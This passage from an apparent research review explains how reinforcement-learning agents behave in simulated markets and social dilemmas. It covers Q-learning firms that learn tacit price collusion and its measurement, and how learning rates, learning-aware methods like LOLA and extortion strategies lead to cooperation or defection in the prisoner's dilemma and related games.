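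To see why, suppose that any given rival has run out of goods 30% of the time when a shopper arrives. An expensive firm makes a sale only if every cheaper firm on the shopper's list has run out. If the shopper visits two firms, the expensive firm has one rival and makes a sale on 30% of visits. If the shopper visits five, all four rivals must have run out, which happens on only 0.8% of visits. Being cheap becomes more valuable as shoppers visit more firms. The cheapest of the 100 firms is the first choice of every shopper who visits it, which is 2% of shoppers if each visits two firms and 5% if each visits five.

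Brusatin and colleagues then kept the number of firms compared at five and added learners.

| Learners | Policies | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Shared | Undercut the market and sell a lot |
| 3 or more | Shared | Charge about the market price and sell moderate amounts |
| 3 | Separate | All undercut |
| 4 or more | Separate | Some undercut, others charge the market price |
| 15 or more | Separate | As above, and a third group charges very high prices |

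Brusatin and colleagues explain the second row by saying that competition forces three or more learners to charge market prices to stay profitable. This is hard to accept because, in the third row, three learners with separate policies all undercut the market and earned much more than three with a shared policy, so the market had room for three undercutters. Sharing the lowest price also loses each firm few first-choice customers. If three firms tie for the lowest price, about 14.4% of shoppers visit at least one of them, which gives each firm 4.8% of shoppers as first-choice customers, compared with 5% for a lone undercutter.

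The shared table is a more likely cause. Firms that use the same table respond the same way whenever they observe the same thing, so they tend to cut prices together and none can settle into a different role. If this is right, the switch at three learners has as much to do with how the firms learned as with how many there were. Brusatin and colleagues didn't test the two explanations against each other.

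### Good for whom?

The learners earned more than the rule-following firms in every version. When the learners shared a policy, their average profit dropped sharply when a third learner joined, then declined slowly as more joined. When they had separate policies, they earned more overall because some could keep undercutting while others avoided competing with them. The learners could not communicate, and each tried only to raise its own profit.

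The wider economy did better with the shared policy. Total output was higher with any number of learners than with none, but it was highest when 7 to 15 learners shared a policy and charged market prices. With three or more such learners, output also fluctuated less than with none. With only one or two, it fluctuated more, because the undercutting drove rule-following firms into bankruptcy. Output was less steady with separate policies than with a shared one, although the difference shrank as more learners adopted market prices.

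The researchers also tested how an economy with seven learners coped with a sudden 30% rise in households' willingness to spend. Both kinds of learners met the extra demand faster and with less inflation than the rule-following firms alone, and the shared policy did this best.

Separate policies are therefore better for the learning firms, while a shared policy is better for the whole economy, judged by the level and steadiness of output. The economy also includes the rule-following firms, which do worst when the learners undercut them. The best number of learners also depends on whose outcome is measured. Learners with a shared policy each earn the most when there are one or two of them, but output peaks when there are 7 to 15. Output is only a rough guide to how well households live, because it doesn't show who gets the goods.

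### How far to trust the result

Each learner in this study saw only two numbers, rounded to the nearest of a few values, so it had to treat many different situations as the same. Brusatin and colleagues varied the number of learners only in the market where shoppers compare five firms, and at most a fifth of the consumer-goods firms learned. Their averages come from repeated tests of trained policies. These tests measure how much the economy varies from run to run, but not whether training again would produce the same strategies.

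They also didn't check whether the learned policies form an equilibrium. They describe Q-learning as a way to approximate a best response, and note that computing an equilibrium in a model of this size is infeasible. A partial check would be to freeze every learner except one, retrain that one and see whether its profit rises. Such checks are worth making because reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy without any sign of having done so, as Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

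The shared policy forces firms to behave alike in like situations, so it can't show whether they would have done so without it. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga, 2025) avoids this problem in a later simulation, where households learn how much to work and how much of their wealth to spend. The households share one neural network, but its inputs can include each household's own productivity, so it can learn different behaviour for different households.

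Gabriele and colleagues also compared their results with known answers. A single learning household reproduced the standard textbook solution, and 20 identical learning households reproduced a well-known model of an economy with a very large number of households. These matches suggest that independent learners can find an equilibrium when each affects the others only through economy-wide totals. Nobody has proved that they will do so in general, and the comparison with many households covered only identical ones.

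### Two firms that watch each other

Learners in Brusatin's market saw only the average price, so they couldn't tell which rival had cut its price or respond to that rival in particular. In a market with two or three firms, each can watch the others. Economists have long worried about *tacit collusion*, in which such firms keep prices high without discussing it because each expects a price cut to provoke another. By the usual definition, collusion requires both high prices and some punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable.

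Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether Q-learning firms would find such an arrangement by themselves. In their main experiment, two identical firms repeatedly choose among 15 prices, and each remembers only the prices that both charged in the previous period. Every unit costs 1 to make. If firm $i$ charges $p_i$, it sells to a fraction of potential buyers equal to

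$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1 + \sum_j e^{(2-p_j)/0.25}}$$

where the sum runs over all the firms and the 1 stands for buying nothing. The cheaper firm sells more, but the other still keeps some customers. The table gives the profits that follow from this formula, along with the buyers' surplus, a standard measure of how much better off buyers are for being able to buy.

| Prices | Profit of A | Profit of B | Buyers' surplus |
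|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.715 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.327 |
| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 | 0.457 |

If the firms meet only once, the equilibrium price is 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. That price is best for the two firms as a group, but raising the price from 1.47 to 1.92 costs buyers 0.388 and earns the firms only 0.229 combined.

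If both firms charge 1.92, either can gain about 0.07 in one period by undercutting the other. But if both then charge 1.47 in the next period, the undercutter loses about 0.11, even after discounting at 0.95. A single period of competitive prices is therefore enough to make undercutting unprofitable, if the other firm has learned to respond this way and the undercutter has learned to expect it.

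Calvano and colleagues measured profits by the *profit gain*, which is 0% if the firms earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit. In 1,000 sessions with two firms, the average gain was 85%. The researchers then forced one firm to cut its price for one period. The other firm cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. If both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54. In more than 95% of cases, the firm forced to cut its price ended up worse off.

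The firms also priced much more competitively when punishment couldn't work. Without memory of past prices, their gains were small. With a discount factor of 0.35, which makes future losses matter little, the gain fell to 16%. This suggests that the firms kept prices high because of how rivals would respond, not just because they were bad at learning.

### More firms

The average profit gain was 64% with three learning firms and 56% with four. The benchmarks used to calculate the gain also change with the number of firms, so the drop alone doesn't show a steady move towards competition. The next table uses the same demand formula to convert the gains back into profits.

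| Firms | Competitive profit, each | Monopoly profit, each | Profit gain | Learned profit, each | Learned profit above competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.223 | 0.337 | 85% | 0.320 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.120 | 0.250 | 64% | 0.203 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.201 | 56% | 0.148 | 82% |

Whether adding firms weakens collusion depends partly on how collusion is measured. Four firms get a smaller share of the possible gain from collusion than two do. But competition among four firms would have left each with very little profit, so learned pricing raises their profits by a larger percentage.

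Some of the drop in the profit gain comes from too little practice rather than from more competition. A firm's table has 3,375 entries with two firms, about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four, but the amount of exploration stayed the same. When Calvano and colleagues gave three firms more exploration and a lower learning rate, the gain rose from 64% to nearly 75%.

Differences between the firms mattered less than economists usually expect. When one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, the gain was still 71%. The gain fell further, to below 60%, and punishments became mild when one firm entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average.

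### Is it too slow to matter?

With typical settings, the two firms needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if they changed prices every hour. Calvano and colleagues replied that prices start to rise long before learning is complete and that firms could train their software in a simulation first. But training in a simulation has limited benefit, because firms learn to coordinate with particular partners. When the researchers paired firms that had trained with different rivals, the profit gain fell to about 20% at first. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not completely.

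Another reply is that a better learning method would be faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a method that uses neural networks, which let a firm apply what it learns about one price to similar prices. It took about 50,000 periods, or a little under six years of hourly prices, but produced much less collusion. The average gain was about 30% with two firms and 25% with three. Undercutting was unprofitable in only 36% of tests with two firms and 30% with three, although when it was profitable, the benefit was usually tiny. With four firms, punishments took about 100,000 periods to appear.

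A gain of 30% is also weak evidence of collusion. Firms that set prices at random would have a gain of about 40% in this market, because most of the available prices are above the competitive level. The punishments in Frick's runs are better evidence, but most forced price cuts were not punished strongly enough to deter them.

### Did the firms just fail to explore?

Firms may also charge high prices because they never found out that undercutting is profitable. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) proved in *Learning to Charge More* that this can happen with any number of Q-learning firms. Suppose two firms start with every estimate in their tables at zero and a learning rate of 0.1. Both happen to charge the monopoly price of 1.92, and each earns 0.337. Each firm's estimate for that price rises to about 0.034, while its estimates for all other prices stay at zero. If exploration ends before either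 firm has tried another price, both will charge 1.92 forever.

The same thing could have happened at the competitive price, since a profit of 0.223 also beats zero. Chica and colleagues therefore conclude that the prices the firms happen to try early on determine which prices they settle on. Economists call high prices *spurious* collusion if they persist only because the firms haven't discovered undercutting, and *genuine* collusion if punishments sustain them. Spurious collusion is generally not an equilibrium, so a firm that explored a bit more would break it, but until then it harms buyers just as much as genuine collusion.

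John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes raised a related objection. They found that prices typically fell to the competitive level when firms updated their estimates for every price after each period, not just the one they charged, by working out what each would have earned. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that firms which update only their estimate for the price they charged can still learn genuine collusion if they explore at random. Their original study supports this, because its firms punished forced price cuts, and firms that had never discovered undercutting would have no reason to punish it. But this evidence covers only the settings they tested, and Chica and colleagues' proof shows that other settings can produce high prices without punishment.

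### Who chooses the settings?

Calvano and colleagues gave both firms the same learning rate and the same schedule for exploring less over time. To examine whether competing firms would choose those settings, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, treated the choice as a game. Each of two firms picks a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for its Q-learner. The learners then play 40,000 rounds of a simple pricing game in which the firm with the lower price gets every customer. The researchers simulated all one million pairings of 1,000 settings per firm, 40 times each.

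In the only equilibrium pair of settings, both firms used a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of about 0.28 and a discount factor of 0.22. Their prices jumped around and averaged only slightly above the competitive level. At the settings that gave the firms the highest profits, at least one firm would want to change its own settings. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that high prices between Q-learners require the firms to coordinate on their settings, and that regulators should treat such coordination as explicit collusion.

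Carissimo and colleagues' result depends on counting the profits firms earn while learning. A firm loses profit while it explores, but if it stops, it becomes predictable and its rival can exploit that. Calvano and colleagues counted only profits after learning had finished, which makes sense if firms can train in a realistic simulation. Carissimo and colleagues' objection is strong for firms that learn on real customers and choose their software independently. It is weaker if many sellers get their software from the same supplier or platform, which could choose the settings for all of them.

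### Firms with different algorithms

Real competitors may use different learning methods, and several recent studies suggest that this makes collusion harder. In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) compared Q-learning with two neural-network methods, DQN and PPO. In a market like Calvano's, pairs of Q-learners had a profit gain of about 60%, pairs of DQN firms about 10% and pairs of PPO firms about zero.

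They then trained a pair of Q-learners, froze the policy of one and let a new DQN or PPO firm learn to compete with it. The frozen Q-learner kept charging about 1.8, while the new firm settled at about 1.6 and earned more than the monopoly profit. The Q-learner's profit fell to around the competitive level.

The newcomer earned far more against the frozen policy than a typical Q-learner did, so the Q-learner's original partner had probably missed a chance to undercut. In Calvano and colleagues' study, by contrast, each trained firm already earned within about 0.2% of the most it could against its rival. The high prices in Deng and colleagues' study therefore look more like spurious collusion, even though both studies used Q-learning in nearly the same market. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) also found trained Q-learners easy to fool.

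Deng and colleagues conclude that a mixture of algorithms encourages competition, but their results for DQN against PPO are less clear. In one version, PPO charged close to the competitive price while DQN drifted up towards the monopoly price and did worse. In the other, the two charged similar prices. The results for PPO against itself are not settled either. Frick reports that in the same kind of market, PPO reached a gain above 80% within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever the rival did. Deng and colleagues trained PPO for 100,000 periods, which may have given each firm time to learn to undercut the other.

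Other kinds of mismatch between firms can also reduce collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a Q-learner with a language-model agent, and their prices kept falling back towards the competitive level. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) had two Q-learners change their prices at random times instead of at the same time, and found that this can reduce collusion. Firms may also collude less if they know less about each other. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, Q-learners that could see only their own last price or two ended up charging close to competitive prices, while those that could also see their rival's prices stayed well above them. This fits the comparison with Brusatin's market, where no firm could observe a particular rival.

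*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) identifies a class of learners that, unlike Q-learners, don't end up colluding. So a market's prices may depend on which learning methods its firms use as much as on the number of firms. Simulations with Q-learners may therefore be a poor guide to real markets, because there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices, as *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) points out.

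*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of real petrol stations in Germany, where profit margins rose after both of two local rivals adopted pricing software, but not after only one did. Frick puts the rise at almost a third and notes that it took a couple of years to appear. This is what we would expect if high prices depend on each firm's software responding to the other's. But we can't tell from the margins how the software worked, and it is still unknown whether it learned by trial and error as the simulated firms do.

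## Why do selfish learners defect in one population and cooperate in another?

In Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, firms kept prices high because each would respond to a rival's price cut. Similar responses can lead agents to cooperate in the *prisoner's dilemma*. In a simple version, the donation game, each of two agents either cooperates, which lowers its own payoff by $c$ and raises the other's by a larger amount $b$, or defects, which changes neither payoff. The table shows an agent's payoff when $b$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.5.

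| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 1 | 0 |

A player earns 0.5 more by defecting, whatever the co-player does. In a single round, the only equilibrium is therefore for both to defect and get 0, even though each would get 0.5 if both cooperated. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, trace the problem to two motives, the temptation to cheat and the fear of being cheated. The prisoner's dilemma has both, while the hawk-dove game has only the temptation and the stag hunt has only the fear.

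If the same two agents play many rounds, each can react to the other's earlier moves. An agent that plays *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies its co-player's last move. If later rounds matter enough, two agents playing tit-for-tat are in equilibrium, and so are two agents that always defect. There are infinitely many other equilibria, so knowing the game isn't enough to predict what learners will do.

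### When cooperating pays

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) studied agents that react only to the co-player's last move. Such an agent cooperates with probability $p$ if the co-player cooperated and with probability $q$ if the co-player defected. An agent with a high $q$ is forgiving. An agent's *reciprocity*, $r = p - q$, measures how much its behaviour depends on what the co-player did.

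Suppose an agent cooperates in a fraction $x_1$ of rounds in the long run, and its co-player in a fraction $x_2$. The agent's average payoff per round is $bx_2 - cx_1$. The co-player cooperates with probability $p$ after the agent cooperates and $q$ after it defects, so

$$x_2 = p\,x_1 + q\,(1 - x_1) = q + r\,x_1$$

Substituting this into the payoff gives

$$bq + (br - c)\,x_1$$

One more unit of cooperation therefore changes the agent's payoff by $br - c$. With $b = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the agent gains 0.2 if the co-player's reciprocity $r$ is 0.7 and loses 0.2 if it is 0.3. An equally selfish learner will move towards cooperation in the first case and towards defection in the second. The threshold is $r = c/b$, or 0.5 here.

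| Co-player's strategy | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | Payoff from always defecting | Payoff from always cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Strong reciprocity | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weak reciprocity | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

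An agent gains the same amount by defecting instead of cooperating whether its co-player always cooperates or always defects, because neither co-player reacts to what the agent does. Adding unconditional cooperators to a population therefore gives selfish learners no reason to cooperate. Against *generous tit-for-tat*, which always returns cooperation and forgives half of all defections, the agent gets a payoff of 0.5 whatever it does.

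### Learning at different speeds

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that started with random values of $p$ and $q$. At each step, every agent played the repeated game with the whole population. It then changed $p$ and $q$ in the direction that raised its own average payoff fastest, by an amount that depended on its learning rate. The agents calculated this direction exactly instead of finding it by trial and error. Both probabilities stayed between 0.001 and 0.999, so agents occasionally made mistakes.

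When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting, with payoffs near zero. When the rates averaged 0.2 but ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, the population approached generous tit-for-tat and earned almost 0.5 per agent per round, close to the maximum possible.

Both populations become less cooperative at first. With random strategies, the average reciprocity is zero, so cooperating lowers an agent's own reward, and every agent reduces both $p$ and $q$. Fast learners are the first to defect nearly all the time. When almost everyone defects, an agent uses $q$ in nearly every round and rarely uses $p$. The slow learners therefore keep lowering $q$ while $p$ barely changes. Against a population of constant defectors, $q$ falls 999 times as fast as $p$.

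Eventually no agent forgives defection, but some slow learners that started with a high $p$ still have a high $p$. In the population with equal learning rates, the average $p$ is higher at this point, but the highest values have disappeared.

A few highly reciprocal agents can matter more than higher average reciprocity because when two of them meet, each responds to the other's cooperation by cooperating again. By Wolfe and Plotkin's formulas, if an agent has a reciprocity of 0.9 and almost never forgives, one co-player like itself pushes its $p$ up as strongly as about 42 constant defectors push it down. For an agent that always defects, the same reciprocal co-player offsets only about 1.5 defectors. The reciprocal agents therefore reinforce each other first, and the defectors follow once enough of the population is reciprocal.

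When most agents' reciprocity is above 0.5, being more forgiving also increases an agent's reward, so $q$ rises. It stops rising near 0.5, where reciprocity has fallen back to the threshold. In the simulation, one agent then began to exploit the others' forgiveness. The others became less forgiving in response, and the swings gradually shrank.

Wolfe and Plotkin also changed the learning rates once forgiveness had disappeared. The population that started with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after they gave all its agents the same low rate. The population that started with equal rates still ended in defection after they gave its agents varied rates. So varied rates helped by preserving high reciprocity early on, but couldn't restore it once it was gone.

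Varied learning rates don't always make cooperation possible. A wider spread allowed cooperation at lower ratios of benefit to cost, but at some ratios no spread was enough. Outcomes were mixed in populations of 10 and almost fully predictable in populations of 1,000. A mixture of fast and slow learners isn't good for every group either. On Zhang and Zhao's ring of patches, the largest losses came when cooperators learned fast and defectors slowly.

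With small random changes to the agents' strategies at each step, a population with equal learning rates also approached generous tit-for-tat. But when Wolfe and Plotkin ran 1,000 isolated pairs with random changes, 98.9% of them fell below 5% cooperation. A pair that stops reciprocating has no third agent from which to relearn reciprocity.

### Taking the co-player's learning into account

When an agent has high reciprocity, its co-players learn to cooperate, which benefits the agent later. An independent learner, or *naive learner*, doesn't account for that benefit when it updates its policy. A *learning-aware agent* takes into account how its actions change what its co-players learn.

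An early method of this kind was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced. Let $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ be agent 1's expected total reward when $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the numbers that define the two agents' policies. A naive learner changes $\theta_1$ to increase this reward while treating $\theta_2$ as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

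$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\frac{\partial V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)}{\partial \theta_2}$$

where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the change that a naive co-player with learning rate $\eta$ would make next. Since $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, the agent can choose a policy that steers the co-player's learning.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents learned policies consistent with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive learners. The next table shows Foerster and colleagues' average rewards, converted to the scale used above, where mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 0.5 and mutual defection gives 0.

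| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| LOLA and naive | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 0.48 | 0.48 |

If two naive learners play each other, either one would gain by switching to LOLA, and the other would then gain by switching too. A more elaborate version of LOLA, which assumes that the co-player also uses LOLA, got less reward against a LOLA agent than LOLA did.

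LOLA's learning rule needs the co-player's policy parameters, which a competitor would rarely reveal. It also assumes the co-player is naive, even when the co-player uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped itself. *LOQA* (2024) lists several attempts to repair LOLA, including COLA, which addresses this false assumption, and SOS, which blends LOLA with a more stable learning rule.

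### How extortion can lead to cooperation

A learning-aware agent can get a higher payoff from a naive learner than mutual cooperation would give it. Suppose it cooperates 70% of the time after its co-player cooperates and never after a defection, so its reciprocity is 0.7. A naive co-player gets 0.2 by always cooperating and 0 by always defecting, so it learns to cooperate. The learning-aware agent then gets 0.65, compared with 0.5 from mutual cooperation. Researchers call this *extortion*. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that such strategies exist for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

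If two agents both use this strategy, each cooperates only 70% as often as the other. This is possible only if neither cooperates, so both end up with nothing. But since each agent's co-player has a reciprocity of 0.7, each can gain 0.2 for every extra unit of cooperation. If both keep learning, they have a selfish reason to cooperate more.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even when they started by always defecting. Two of these extorting agents then learned to cooperate when trained against each other. Agents also learned to cooperate in a mixed pool of naive and learning-aware agents, but in a pool of only learning-aware agents they kept defecting.

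The mixed pool produced cooperation because the two kinds of agent updated their policies at different speeds. A naive learner updated its policy after each batch of games, while a learning-aware agent played and remembered many batches before updating its own. The learning-aware agent could therefore see a naive co-player change and learn which of its own actions had caused the change. In a pool of only learning-aware agents, no agent's policy changed during those batches, so none could discover that reciprocity leads others to cooperate.

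This also helps explain why LOLA succeeds. A LOLA agent imagines its co-player taking a few naive learning steps, starting from the co-player's current policy. The imagined co-player learns, so extorting it increases the agent's reward, but after so few steps it still resembles the real co-player, which may itself be extorting. When Meulemans and colleagues increased the number of imagined steps, the agents' rewards fell because both tried to extort and neither gave in. Adding an ordinary learning update against the co-player's current policy improved the results.

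Their own method learns by trial and error from the long history of games, without needing the co-player's parameters. A naive learner that trains on a hundred games at once changes little in response to any single action, so learning-aware agents can easily miss their influence on it. The method adds up these small effects over all the games in a batch. Agents trained with M-FOS, an earlier method that gave these delayed effects too little weight, ended up defecting.

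### Cooperation without special learning rules

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues obtained cooperation without telling agents to consider each other's learning. Their agents used small neural networks that remembered the whole of the current 100-round game. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learners weren't told which kind of co-player they faced.

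The researchers tried two learning methods. A2C, a standard method, makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. The other, which they called PPI, trains a network to predict how the game will continue and favours actions with better predicted results. Over ten runs with different random starting points, agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other.

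The learners defected again when the researchers removed the fixed strategies, so that learners trained only with each other. They also defected when the researchers kept the fixed strategies but identified each learner's co-player before the game, by giving the co-player's exact probabilities if it was fixed or a label if it was another learner.

To find out why, Weis and colleagues broke the process into steps. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to work out during a game how its co-player behaved and to respond accordingly. This is necessary because no single response suits every co-player. If the fixed strategies had used only $p$ and $q$, both random, cooperation would have been the best response to one in eight of them and defection to the rest. (The strategies in the experiment also reacted to their own last move, so the actual proportion may differ.)

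The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The frozen agent's network no longer changed, but the agent still adapted its behaviour during each game, so the new agent could extort it. On the scale used above, the new agent earned about 0.45 per round with PPI and 0.63 with A2C. Finally, the researchers trained two extorting agents against each other. As each agent tried to extort the other, it made the other cooperate more within a game, and the updates between games then reinforced this cooperation.

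This explains why both changes mattered. Without fixed strategies in the pool, the agents have little reason to learn to adapt during a game. If they know who their co-player is, they can learn one policy for fixed strategies and another for learners, and the second doesn't need to adapt at all. In the mixed pool, agents can't tell fixed strategies from learners as easily, so they also adapt when they play other learners.

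The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. For PPI, removing the fixed strategies also changed the data on which the network first trained, so either change could have affected the result. The A2C comparison did not have this problem. But when two A2C extorters trained against each other, cooperation rose at first and then collapsed in some of the five runs.

Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in this way, since these models also adapt to recent input. The researchers tested only small networks playing the prisoner's dilemma.

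### Large populations and single encounters

In the experiments described so far, agents played repeatedly with the same co-player. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 200,000 learners. At every step, the learners formed new random pairs, played a single round, and then updated their policies using either naive learning or LOLA.

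Their stag hunt is like Skyrms's, except that a hare is worth 1 and a successful stag hunt gives each hunter $s$. The agents first chose stag about half the time. Populations of naive learners learned to hunt hare, while populations of LOLA agents learned to hunt stag. In mixed populations with $s = 1.8$, LOLA agents led everyone to hunt stag only if they made up more than 86% of the population.

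When $s$ was 2, no LOLA agents were necessary, because hunting stag has a higher payoff than hunting hare if more than $1/s$ of the population hunts stag. This threshold is 50% when $s = 2$, so the population already starts at the boundary between the two basins of attraction. When $s = 1.8$, the threshold is about 56%, and LOLA agents have to make up the difference. Skyrms's payoffs correspond to an $s$ of 1.33 and a threshold of 75%, so an even larger share of LOLA agents would be necessary, if any share were enough.

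LOLA agents don't necessarily benefit from steering other agents in this setting. An agent that makes its partner more likely to hunt stag will almost certainly not meet that partner again soon, so most of the benefit goes to others. LOLA agents still update as if each partner would be there after learning, and in the stag hunt this mistake happens to help everyone.

Learning awareness didn't help in the hawk-dove game. Two LOLA agents that trained only with each other played hawk 70% of the time, which was more often than at equilibrium and left both worse off. In the large population, average behaviour approached the same equilibrium with either learning rule, but took longer to settle with LOLA. Learning awareness can help a population reach the better of two equilibria, but it can't make a good outcome stable in a game where agents can't respond to each other.

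In rock-paper-scissors, populations of naive learners split into three equal groups, one that almost always played rock, one paper and one scissors. LOLA agents all learned to choose at random, even when 70% of the population was naive. The game is zero-sum, so this reduced the variety of behaviour without changing the total reward.

### What kind of variety helps?

Agents can also meet more varied behaviour by changing partners. In *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, Merrill and McAvoy (2025) compared agents that always kept the same partner with agents that got a new random partner after each repeated game. The agents with random partners earned much larger rewards on average across several social dilemmas, which are games where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off when all do so.

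| Study | What varies | Without this variety | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and Plotkin | Learning rates | Constant defection | Generous tit-for-tat |
| Meulemans and colleagues | Naive learners alongside learning-aware agents | Learning-aware agents defect | Learning-aware agents cooperate with each other |
| Weis and colleagues | Fixed strategies alongside learners | Learners defect | Learners cooperate with each other |
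| Merrill and McAvoy | Partners | Low rewards | Higher average rewards |

These kinds of variety help in different ways. Slow learners preserve reciprocity that the population already has, so they can't help if no agent starts with enough of it. The naive learners in Meulemans and colleagues' pool give learning-aware agents partners whose behaviour they can change. The random fixed strategies in Weis and colleagues' pool don't learn, but they make the learners adaptable.

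Starting strategies can also look varied but behave similarly. Merrill and McAvoy sampled 100,000 strategies in two ways. When they drew each strategy's probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, they were widely spread, but the strategies missed many extreme kinds of behaviour. Drawing mostly values near 0 or 1 gave a wider range of behaviour. They warn that if the range of starting strategies is too narrow, random partners may be no better than a single fixed one.

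Earlier studies found that random partners lead to widespread defection. Merrill and McAvoy suggest this was because those studies used Q-learning, single-round games, or too little training. The single-round explanation is convincing, because a co-player that can't react has an effective reciprocity of zero, so cooperating with it always loses $c$.

Wolfe and Plotkin's population with equal learning rates is harder to reconcile with the benefits of random partners, because its agents played repeated games with everyone and still ended up defecting. This may be because each agent averaged its results over the whole population before updating, which removes the randomness of meeting one partner at a time. Cooperation appeared when Wolfe and Plotkin added random changes, which fits this explanation, but they didn't test having agents meet only a sample of the others.

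### More actions and more players

Most of these results come from games with two actions, but Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners took every coin they could. When two LOLA agents played together, about 80% of the coins they collected were their own colour. The share fell to about 60% when they had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour, compared with about 50% for agents that ignore colour.

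Meulemans and colleagues used a simplified version of the game CleanUp, in which two agents collect apples from an orchard. The apples grow more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted, and an agent that cleans the river can't harvest at the same time. Agents can also "zap" each other, which freezes the target for a while. Learning-aware agents that trained in a mixed pool divided the cleaning more fairly, zapped each other less and earned more than agents trained with earlier methods.

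Merrill and McAvoy's games include a donation game with two levels of cooperation, where the lower level is better for the group, and a prisoner's dilemma in which repeated defection damages the environment and makes every outcome negative. Random partners helped in these games too, so the benefit isn't limited to a single choice between cooperating and defecting.

There is much less evidence about games with more than two players. Even in the simulations with thousands of agents, each game had only two players. Fatima and colleagues point out that cooperation that two players can sustain may break down in a larger group, where the effect of one player's actions is harder to notice.

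Extending the two-player calculation to larger groups shows the problem. Suppose each agent's contribution of $b$ is split equally among the others, and each agent reacts to the fraction of the others who cooperated in the last round. If $b = 1$, $c = 0.5$ and everyone else has the same reciprocity, an agent gains by cooperating only if that reciprocity is above 0.5 in a group of two, 0.9 in a group of ten and 0.99 in a group of a hundred. The threshold might rise less steeply if agents could direct their response at the defector.

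### Is the cooperation fair, and does it last?

A naive learner can gain from being extorted and still get a worse deal than its partner. In Foerster and colleagues' experiment, the naive learner's payoff was about 0.005 with another naive learner and 0.23 with a LOLA agent, but the LOLA agent got 0.36. In the apple game, naive learners earned more with Meulemans and colleagues' agents than with agents trained by earlier methods, but they cleaned more than their partners did.

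Agents that learn through mutual extortion treat each other more equally, but they don't learn to cooperate with everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperated with other learning-aware agents but still extorted naive ones, without being told which was which. Partway through training, Weis and colleagues' agents began each game by trying to extort their co-player, and mostly defected if it turned out to be a fixed strategy that didn't reward cooperation.

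Generous tit-for-tat treats co-players better, but it doesn't protect the agents that use it. An agent that always defects against it gets 0.5, the same as if it had cooperated, so it has no selfish reason to stop. The defection lowers the generous agent's payoff from 0.5 to −0.25.

This indifference also makes cooperation fragile. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), pairs of learners started with a cooperative strategy in a prisoner's dilemma where each agent could respond to a simulation of the other's behaviour. Cooperation between naive learners began to decline after a few hundred learning steps, while cooperation between LOLA agents lasted for all 1,000 steps of the test.

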